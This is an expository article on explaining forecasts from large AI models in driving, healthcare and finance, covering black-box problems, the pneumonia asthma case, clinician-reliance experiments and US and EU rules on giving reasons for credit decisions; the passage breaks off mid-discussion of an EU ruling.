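# Explaining forecasts made by large AI models in driving, healthcare and finance

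## Large models as forecasters, and why they are called black boxes

Large pretrained models are neural networks that developers train on broad collections of text, images or measurements before applying them to particular tasks. People increasingly use them to forecast. A bank can use one to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, a hospital can estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, and a carmaker can plan a car's path over the next few seconds. A forecaster is any model that predicts an unknown or future outcome, whether its output is a number, a probability or a planned path. Explaining a forecast means saying why the model produced it, either in one case or as part of the model's general behavior. The demand for explanations is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. Researchers have built many explanation methods, mostly for far smaller models. How well these methods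 work on large models depends on the kind of forecaster and on what makes it hard to understand.

### A forecaster that anyone can read

Suppose a hospital predicts how many beds it will need with this formula:

tomorrow = 20 + 0.8 × today

If patients fill 110 beds today, the forecast is 20 + 88 = 108. The two fixed numbers, the coefficients, tell a user nearly everything about how the forecaster behaves. Each extra patient today adds 0.8 to tomorrow's forecast and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the forecast for the day after. There is also a resting level, 100, because 20 + 0.8 × 100 gives 100 again. Subtracting it from both sides gives

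tomorrow − 100 = 0.8 × (today − 100)

so the forecast closes a fifth of the gap to 100 every day. From 110 it goes to 108, then 106.4, then 105.1, and half the gap is gone in about three days. What-if questions are easy too: had today's count been 90, the forecast would have been 92. And a user can see what played no part at all. Yesterday's count is not in the formula, and neither is the weather.

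Statisticians call this a first-order autoregression, and economists use a larger version for several series at once, the vector autoregression. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, use inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate as their example. Each coefficient measures how much a past value of one series adds to the forecast of another. Because the coefficients stay fixed, economists can trace how a shock to one series affects the others, or test whether the history of one helps to predict another. Chen and Wang also give a warning that applies to every kind of explanation. Even if past interest rates improve forecasts of inflation, changing the rate would not necessarily move inflation by the amount the coefficient implies, because the coefficient describes the model, which can be wrong about the world.

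### What a neural network computes instead

A neural network is also a formula with coefficients, called parameters. It has millions or billions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result and passes it on. The numbers between the input and the output are called hidden states. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, without anyone deciding what a given parameter should stand for.

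Nearly all the large models discussed below are transformers, a design that cuts its input into pieces called tokens. In text a token is a word or part of one. In a numerical series it is usually a patch of consecutive values. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then mixes information between tokens by an operation called attention. From each token's vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these in matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

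Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each token's query matches every token's key, and the softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result for each token is an average of the value vectors with those weights.

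Chen and Wang point out that attention keeps the weighted sum over the past but recomputes the weights for every input. The same trained model can give quite different weights to a series with a strong seasonal pattern and a series with a strong trend. No single number corresponds to the 0.8 in the hospital's formula, and a large model repeats the operation through dozens of layers.

### Four ways to get a forecast out of a large model

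The most familiar way to get a forecast from a large model is to ask a language model, a transformer trained to predict the next token of text. The user supplies a question, perhaps with some news articles, and the model answers in words with a probability attached. Numbers can be included in the text as digits. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random, so the same question can produce different forecasts. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. To see how much this matters, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, put 296 questions to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained further for forecasting, asking each question ten times at each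 of ten temperatures. They found the model stable but overconfident throughout.

In forecasting competitions, the language model is often only one part of the forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a pipeline run by the company Cassi AI. The pipeline breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. An explanation of such a forecast would have to cover all of these stages.

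Engineers can also adapt a language model for forecasting by replacing its input and output layers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish this from prompting in text. The new input layer converts stretches of a series into vectors like those the model normally receives for words, and the new output layer converts the last hidden states into predicted values. The layers in between still come from language training, though researchers dispute whether they improve the forecasts. The adapted model writes no text, so there is no chain of thought to inspect.

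A time-series foundation model is trained from the start on numerical series instead of language. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced Google's model of the same name in August. The model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. It rescales each series, splits it into patches of 32 time steps, and alternates between attention over only the earlier patches in a series and attention across related series, such as ice cream sales and a calendar of promotions. To make a forecast, it fills in placeholders for all the future values in a single pass, without retraining on the new series.

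The model outputs a set of quantiles for each future step. The 90% quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model learns to estimate one. Each unit of error adds 0.9 to the training penalty when the outcome lands above the estimated 90% quantile, but only 0.1 when it lands below. Training therefore pushes the estimate up until only about one outcome in ten exceeds it.

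Vision-language-action models plan a car's movement. They convert camera images and any text into tokens, and output both words and a path, typically a short series of positions for the car to pass through. The path is an unusual forecast because the car acts on it, which helps make it true.

### How good the forecasts are

On questions about world events, the best AI systems are now roughly level with very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been 20 points. Individual humans still took the top four places.

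The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 on its own benchmark, ForecastBench, where several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this extrapolation. The firm sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Some ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters and found none that beat the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not beat it either. Parity therefore looks real enough, but on those questions it may partly reflect a good market price that both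 sides could see.

For numerical series, TimesFM-3 leads the GIFT-Eval benchmark in a table that Meyer and colleagues compiled for their own competing model. Its error is 46% of that of a baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier. But public benchmarks overstate the accuracy of such models, because much of the test data has already appeared in some model's training set. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) avoided this problem in *Foundation or Formula* by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. One was a first-order autoregression around 100 with a coefficient of 0.7, which is almost the hospital's formula. Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods won overall. TimesFM-3 was the safer choice over twelve steps because its error never exceeded 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least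 one case. But on one seasonal process, given four or more cycles of history, an automatically fitted classical formula was 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. On 101 real macroeconomic series from after the model's documented training data, the difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods was not statistically significant.

General-purpose language models do worse with raw numbers. In *TFRBench*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found that off-the-shelf models struggled with both the forecasts and the reasoning they wrote to support them. In *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* (Risk.net, 2025), a practitioner raises another problem for finance. Analysts normally test a forecaster on past data, but a language model's training text may already include the outcomes.

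Many forecasts in lending and medicine start from a table with one row per borrower or patient. Tabular foundation models take in past rows with known outcomes and predict the outcome for a new row. Kong and Das (2026), in *Introducing TabFM*, give customer churn and financial fraud as typical uses. In the technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company Prior Labs says its model's most accurate variant ranks first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark and beats the best conventional rival on 96% of the data splits. When the test rows come from a later period, or from a group absent in training such as a new hospital, carefully tuned conventional networks still perform better over the full benchmark, although the Prior Labs model matches them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. A bank faces the first of these conditions when it uses last year's loans to score next year's applicants.

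### Three meanings of "black box"

Ebrahim and colleagues called TimesFM-3 a black box even though they had loaded all 330,710,976 of its parameters onto their own machine and could read every one. People use the phrase for several different obstacles, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

One obstacle is secrecy, which only disclosure would fix. A model's owner may offer it only through an online interface, or publish its parameters but not its training data.

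Complexity is a separate problem. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than ten years to use each parameter of TimesFM-3 once, compared with a few seconds to calculate the hospital's formula. A shorter description of the model might help, provided it stays accurate.

The hardest obstacle is that the numbers inside the model have no agreed meaning. The hospital's 0.8 is the share of today's gap that remains tomorrow. Ebrahim and colleagues write that TimesFM-3's parameters "have no individual interpretation", and the same is true of any single number in a hidden state. Size is not the cause. An autoregression with a million coefficients would be hopeless to follow, yet each coefficient would still measure how much some past value counts. Someone could work through a neural network with fifty parameters by hand in an afternoon and still might not know what its third hidden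 number represented.

Secrecy varies most across the four kinds of forecaster. It is common among language models that answer in words, since many are commercial products and the pipelines around them are often proprietary. A language model with replaced ends is usually open to the people who built it, because they need access to its internals to attach the new layers. Time-series foundation models are often public. Anyone can download TimesFM-3 or t0, though TimesFM-3's licence rules out commercial use and outsiders cannot inspect its training corpus. For driving models, secrecy depends on whether a research group or a carmaker owns them.

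Complexity and the lack of agreed meaning affect all four kinds of model. Language models and driving models produce sentences, which have ordinary meanings, but the computation still passes through hidden states, and the sentences may not describe it. The two kinds that output only numbers produce no readable text between the input history and the output quantiles.

This matters in practice when a model does something unexpected. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) steepened the upward or downward trends in real series and checked whether the forecasts of seven foundation models changed to match. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate of the seven overall, but a straight-line extrapolation followed the steeper trends much better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the foundation models may pull their forecasts back towards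 an average level. The hospital's formula also pulls its forecasts towards an average, but anyone can see that from the 0.8 in it.

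## The argument for explanation and the objections to it

A forecaster that nobody can read is not automatically a problem. If a shop's model of ice cream sales keeps getting the numbers right, the owner may never ask how. People who want explanations in driving, healthcare and finance argue roughly as follows:

1. In these fields, a wrong forecast can badly harm people who did not choose the model.
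2. A model's measured accuracy does not show that it is right in the case at hand, or that it will stay accurate when conditions change.
3. An explanation lets someone catch an error, correct it or contest it.

Therefore, forecasts in these fields should come with explanations.

Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026) make a typical argument for explanation in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They argue that experts who depend on a black box struggle to verify its outputs or detect its biases, and that this is especially worrying in healthcare, finance and criminal justice.

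The first premise is hard to dispute. Patients do not choose the hospital's risk model, and pedestrians do not choose the software that plans a passing car's path. The premise applies less in some areas of finance, since a trader who bets their own money on a forecaster has accepted the risk. The other two premises are more controversial. Even if both are true, the conclusion might not follow, because something other than an explanation might prevent the same harm.

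### Accuracy and the asthma rule

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from an American research project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

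The project also tried a system that learned readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

An accuracy test could not reveal the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and 30 in 100 would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will score very well on held-out patients, because they went to intensive care too. But a hospital that uses the 5% to decide whom to send home could send home patients whose risk of dying there is 30%.

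The researchers assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs, but they worried that they had no way to know what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment and looked safe. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

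Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or a small heatmap that a doctor can look at, and the model adds up their values to get the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of death and the probability of survival. A 10% risk corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that patient's risk from 10% to at least about 23%. The model has 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which average many decision trees.

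The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers could delete or redraw its graph. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. In the AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based system happened not to produce a rule about it.

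This is good evidence that a model can pass an accuracy test and still be dangerous to use. It is weaker evidence about neural networks in particular, because nobody confirmed what the original network had learned. It is plausible that the network learned the asthma pattern, since every readable model trained on the data did. Whether the pattern is an error also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die given the care people normally get. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

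### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Some philosophers of medicine think this argument asks too much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still are not sure why lithium stabilizes mood. They use such drugs because experience and trials have shown that they help. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, and it took a series of trials to refute that theory. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because it cannot understand how the model works is letting patients die for the sake of an explanation that may be wrong. Regulators should instead approve a model for the specific decisions on which it has been tested, much as they approve a drug for specific illnesses.

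The comparison with drugs seems partly right, but the pneumonia network had not passed anything like a drug trial. It had predicted well on old records, which is like noticing that people who took a drug tended to live longer. Doctors would not accept that as proof that the drug works. A trial in which the network decided who went home could have exposed the asthma problem, but only by putting patients at risk. Even that trial might have missed rarer problems. If 10 of 2,000 trial patients were pregnant, doubling their risk of death would barely change the overall death rate.

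Forecasters also depend on their surroundings more than most drugs do. If a hospital changes its admission policy, the meaning of its data changes too. Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the hospital should test again, and that reading a model does not guarantee anyone will foresee the change. The second premise is a strong argument against relying on accuracy on past records. It is considerably weaker against a large, recent trial of the forecaster in the job it will actually do, but many forecasters have had no such trial.

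### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The third premise is about human behavior, so researchers can test it, but average accuracy is a poor test. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 cases out of 100. A doctor who accepts 70% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, makes the right decision in 62 cases, 56 by accepting right advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice. If an explanation persuades the doctor to accept 90% of both right and wrong advice, the doctor is right in 74 cases. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but the doctor catches only 2 of the model's 20 errors, down from 6.

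Wrong advice can badly mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, so the figures measure deference to supposed AI advice and are little evidence of how often real products mislead people.

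In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations could help clinicians who were using a model's predictions. The study predates the common use of language models in medicine. It recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states and showed them short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions, and in three of those six the model was deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received explanations based on the images.

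Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. Clinicians mostly did not recover their accuracy even though the explanations showed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

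The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment that also found little benefit from image explanations. An AI prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image regions that most affected the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

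Language models can give reasons in sentences, which may be easier to assess than colored patches. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and had each radiologist diagnose 20 cases. One group worked without a model, and the other three each received a different kind of output from GPT-4, including its errors.

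| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without a model | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, likeliest first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
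| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. These results are weaker support for explanations than they first appear, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. That group therefore received better advice as well as more reasons. The advantage survived a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 had got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. However, this restriction also removed the cases where the format mattered most.

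Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, which seems to have been harmful. Adding reasoning to a bare diagnosis made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed bad advice. These percentages rest on very few cases, because GPT-4 got only four of the twenty wrong when it reasoned. But when its diagnosis was right and its reasoning was faulty, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, so they do not seem to have been checking the reasoning very closely.

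In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of reason, citations to medical sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

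The physicians also rated whether each citation supported the model's answer. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's 76.9% of the time with apparent support and 34.0% without. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A physician who already found the model's answer tempting may have been more inclined to rate the citation as supportive.

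Outside medicine, the results depend a great deal on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With only the model's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With reasons written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, as expected if the third premise is true. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated a setting where users could not verify the solution, and found that both the model's reasoning text and explanations written afterwards made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

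The most likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions are self-contained, so the reader can check each step of an argument against the passage. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments that are consistent with this. In them, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify made them rely less on wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues' result is a warning that a source can look supportive when it is not.

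This does not explain everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, enough to raise a person's chance of being correct from 50% to 54%, but found no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad. The third premise looks true when an explanation contains something the reader can check independently and the reader does check it. Otherwise the explanation may only make the forecast more persuasive. Most of these experiments also used questions that already had an answer. A loan officer who reads why an applicant will probably default next year can check the stated income, but can't yet check whether the applicant will default.

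### Readable models and better testing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also worries about black boxes in high-stakes decisions, but she argues that people should use models that are readable to begin with instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. She also doubts that readable models are usually less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, many models often fit the data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Mannocci and colleagues note that she also sees the lack of readability as an obstacle to trust and accountability.

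The pneumonia results fit her view, since the readable model had the highest AUC of those that Caruana and colleagues compared on that dataset. They then tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs. The readable model had an AUC of 0.7833, and the best unreadable model had 0.7835. The researchers could show the six terms that raised a given patient's risk most, such as 40 previous inpatient visits, but the readable model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in practice.

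Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to the forecasters in this field. Nobody has a short, readable formula that turns camera images into a safe path or a news archive into the probability of a war. Even for tabular data, the comparisons date from 2015, and newer models such as TabPFN-3.5 have since outperformed conventional rivals on a standard benchmark. A bank or hospital with tabular data should probably still try a readable model first and see how much accuracy it would lose. Rudin's argument about imperfect explanations is also too sweeping if she means it to cover all of them. An explanation such as "The forecast would have changed if the recorded income had been correct" can be true and useful without describing the rest of the model.

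An objection from the opposite direction is that medicine should worry less about explanation. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that existing methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap on an X-ray, for example, can show that a region of the lung mattered without showing what about it mattered. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation of clinical models instead of a requirement for explanation. This validation would be both internal (on patients from the same source as the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere).

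Babic and colleagues reach a similar view in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Requiring explanations of black-box medical devices currently means adding a second model to rationalize the first, and they think this gives users a false sense of understanding. They call it "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. A 2022 review, *To explain or not to explain?*, adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

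The experiments above mostly support these critics on individual decisions. But validation can also miss errors, such as the asthma rule. If other hospitals also send asthmatic patients to intensive care, external validation will confirm the pattern at each of them. Only a trial of the new admission policy or an inspection of what the model has learned would expose the error. So the "false hope" argument is much more convincing about explanations for a doctor at the bedside than about explanations for the people who build and approve the model.

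The need for explanation may also depend on whether a human makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, finds the case against unexplained systems compelling when they act autonomously, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. However, people often defer to wrong advice, so a human who signs off on every forecast may be less of a safeguard than this distinction suggests.

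### Choosing between two forecasters

Suppose a hospital must choose between an unexplained model and a readable one to forecast which pneumonia patients will become dangerously ill. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 will do so unless admitted. The unexplained model misses 10 of them and the readable model misses 16, with the same number of false alarms. On these facts alone, choosing the readable model means sending home six more patients per 1,000 who will become dangerously ill.

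The unexplained model may also have a hidden fault like the asthma rule. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose the fault would cause 30 further misses. Suppose also that developers would have found and removed any such fault in the readable model. The unexplained model's expected misses are then 10 + 30q, which equals the readable model's 16 when q is 0.2. A hospital that puts the chance of such a fault above one in five should prefer the readable model. A good trial would lower q, but moving the model to a new hospital or changing treatment would raise it again.

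Doctors will also review the forecasts. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rejected roughly 70% of the wrong diagnoses in the table, with or without step-by-step reasoning. If doctors here catch 70% of the misses from either model and there is no hidden fault, 3 patients are still missed with the unexplained forecaster and 4.8 with the readable one. The explanations would have to raise the catch rate above 81% to make up for the readable model's lower accuracy. If they were persuasive enough to lower it to 35%, about 10 patients would be missed.

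These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the choice depends on two quantities people rarely measure: the chance of a hidden fault, and how explanations affect the errors reviewers catch. A general preference for explained or unexplained models is not enough to decide.

The hospital may also have a third option, which is to train a readable model on the same data purely to look for patterns like the asthma problem, then repair and test the more accurate model before using it. In the 1990s, researchers found the asthma problem in one model and used that finding to judge another. This approach would not catch faults that only the complex model has, but it would be much better than examining neither model.

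Someone whom a hospital sends home or a bank turns down may want to know why, even if the model makes very few mistakes. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) describes explanation as having a moral function as well as helping people understand. A loan applicant who knows the reasons can challenge the outcome, and Herrera thinks this protects their dignity and autonomy. If that is right, a hospital or bank may owe people an explanation even when explaining does not reduce errors.

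### What an explanation is for

Much of the disagreement arises because people want explanations for different purposes. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists regulatory, scientific, industrial, developmental and social reasons for wanting them. To judge whether an explanation has succeeded, it is more useful to ask who will use it and for what. Five uses come up repeatedly, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

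The case for explanation is strongest in debugging. Developers have weeks to investigate, can compare many forecasts and can change the model if they find something wrong. They mostly need to know how the model behaves in general, as Caruana and colleagues did when they found the missing heart rates. An inaccurate explanation of the computation is worse for them than no explanation, however convincing it sounds.

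A doctor deciding whether to rely on a forecast has minutes at most and only one patient to consider. The doctor needs a way to tell right forecasts from wrong ones, but it need not be an explanation. A track record on similar patients might work better. A stated probability might also help, although in the LSAT experiment probabilities did worse than written reasons. With probabilities, people recovered from more of the model's errors than they did with the answer alone (35.0% against 27.5%), but they also agreed with fewer of its correct answers.

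An applicant can contest a forecast without a full account of the network, but they need facts they can check and dispute, such as a debt they have already repaid. The stated reasons must be the ones that affected the forecast, or the applicant will spend their effort correcting something that made no difference. Giving reasons can also compensate for lower accuracy. If one model refuses 100 creditworthy applicants, and another refuses 120 but gives reasons that let 30 of them prove the mistake, the second leaves 90 wrongly refused.

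People usually assign responsibility after something has gone wrong. An investigator may want to know whether the input was false, whether the developer ignored a known fault, or whether a doctor overruled a correct forecast. To find out, the investigator needs records of what the model received and what the doctor saw, as well as an account of how the model works. An explanation that the doctor saw can also be evidence, since a misleading one may shift some of the blame to whoever supplied it.

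Explanations have to meet the highest standard in scientific discovery, where researchers use the model to learn about the world. An explanation can describe the model correctly and still mislead them. For example, it was accurate to say that the pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, but a researcher who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk would have been wrong, because asthma raises it.

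## What driving, healthcare and finance require to be explained

People who need forecasts explained in lending, medicine and driving differ in how long they can wait for an explanation and what they want to do with it.

| Who asks | About which output | How soon | What they need to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | A refusal, and the score behind it | Within weeks | Correct a false record, improve their standing or challenge the refusal |
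| Bank supervisor | The model's forecasts across all borrowers | During a review | Judge whether the bank controls the model's risks |
| Clinician | A risk or recommendation for one patient | Before acting, sometimes within minutes | Compare it with their own judgment and reject it if necessary |
| Crash investigator | The path a car planned and took | Days for a first report, months for findings | Find the cause and prevent a repeat |

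A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters a second, too fast for anyone in or near it to use an explanation of its path before the car has taken it. The law only loosely reflects differences like this between the three fields. Lending rules come closest to requiring a reason for a single forecast. Rules on medical software mainly concern what a clinician can check, and road safety rules mainly concern what happened.

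### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They must also give reasons for other adverse actions, such as cutting a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires them to state the specific, principal reasons. These must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a reason that is merely plausible would not meet the standard. The requirement is quoted in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B.

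A lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The sample notice in PlainStamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* gives the applicant 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to reply.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" can be enough. But the factor must be specific. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) describes the CFPB's example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, so the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods.

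For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one method of choosing the principal reasons, and these can give different results. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points in total but gets 20 for income and 15 for repayment history. One method compares these points with the averages of applicants who barely passed. If those averages are 30 and 22, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 7 short on history, so income is the main reason. Another method uses the averages of all applicants. If those are 24 and 27, the applicant is 4 points short on income and 12 short on history, so repayment history is the main reason. The lender really scored both factors, but an applicant who received only the first reason would have little idea that history mattered more by the other measure.

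A neural network does not assign separate points to income and credit history, so a lender needs a way to divide the forecast between them before it can give its reasons for denying credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender must provide these reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. The CFPB repeated in 2023 that the duty applies equally to black-box models, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

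Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 circular in the same batch. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the withdrawal notice does not question the content of any of the 67 documents. The agency withdrew them because its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance. The Act and the regulation still require specific reasons, so a lender with a black-box model has the same duty as before but no current official statement about how it applies to such models.

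The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the duty to give reasons, but one limits how applicants can use those reasons. The regulation no longer recognizes claims of disparate impact, where a lender's practice harms one group more than others without targeting it. A notice that cites the shops a customer uses might still help to expose deliberate discrimination, but the customer can no longer use Regulation B to challenge a practice solely for its unequal effect.

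### The European ruling on automated scores

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment of her credit standing by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not supplied it. The court enforcing that ruling then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

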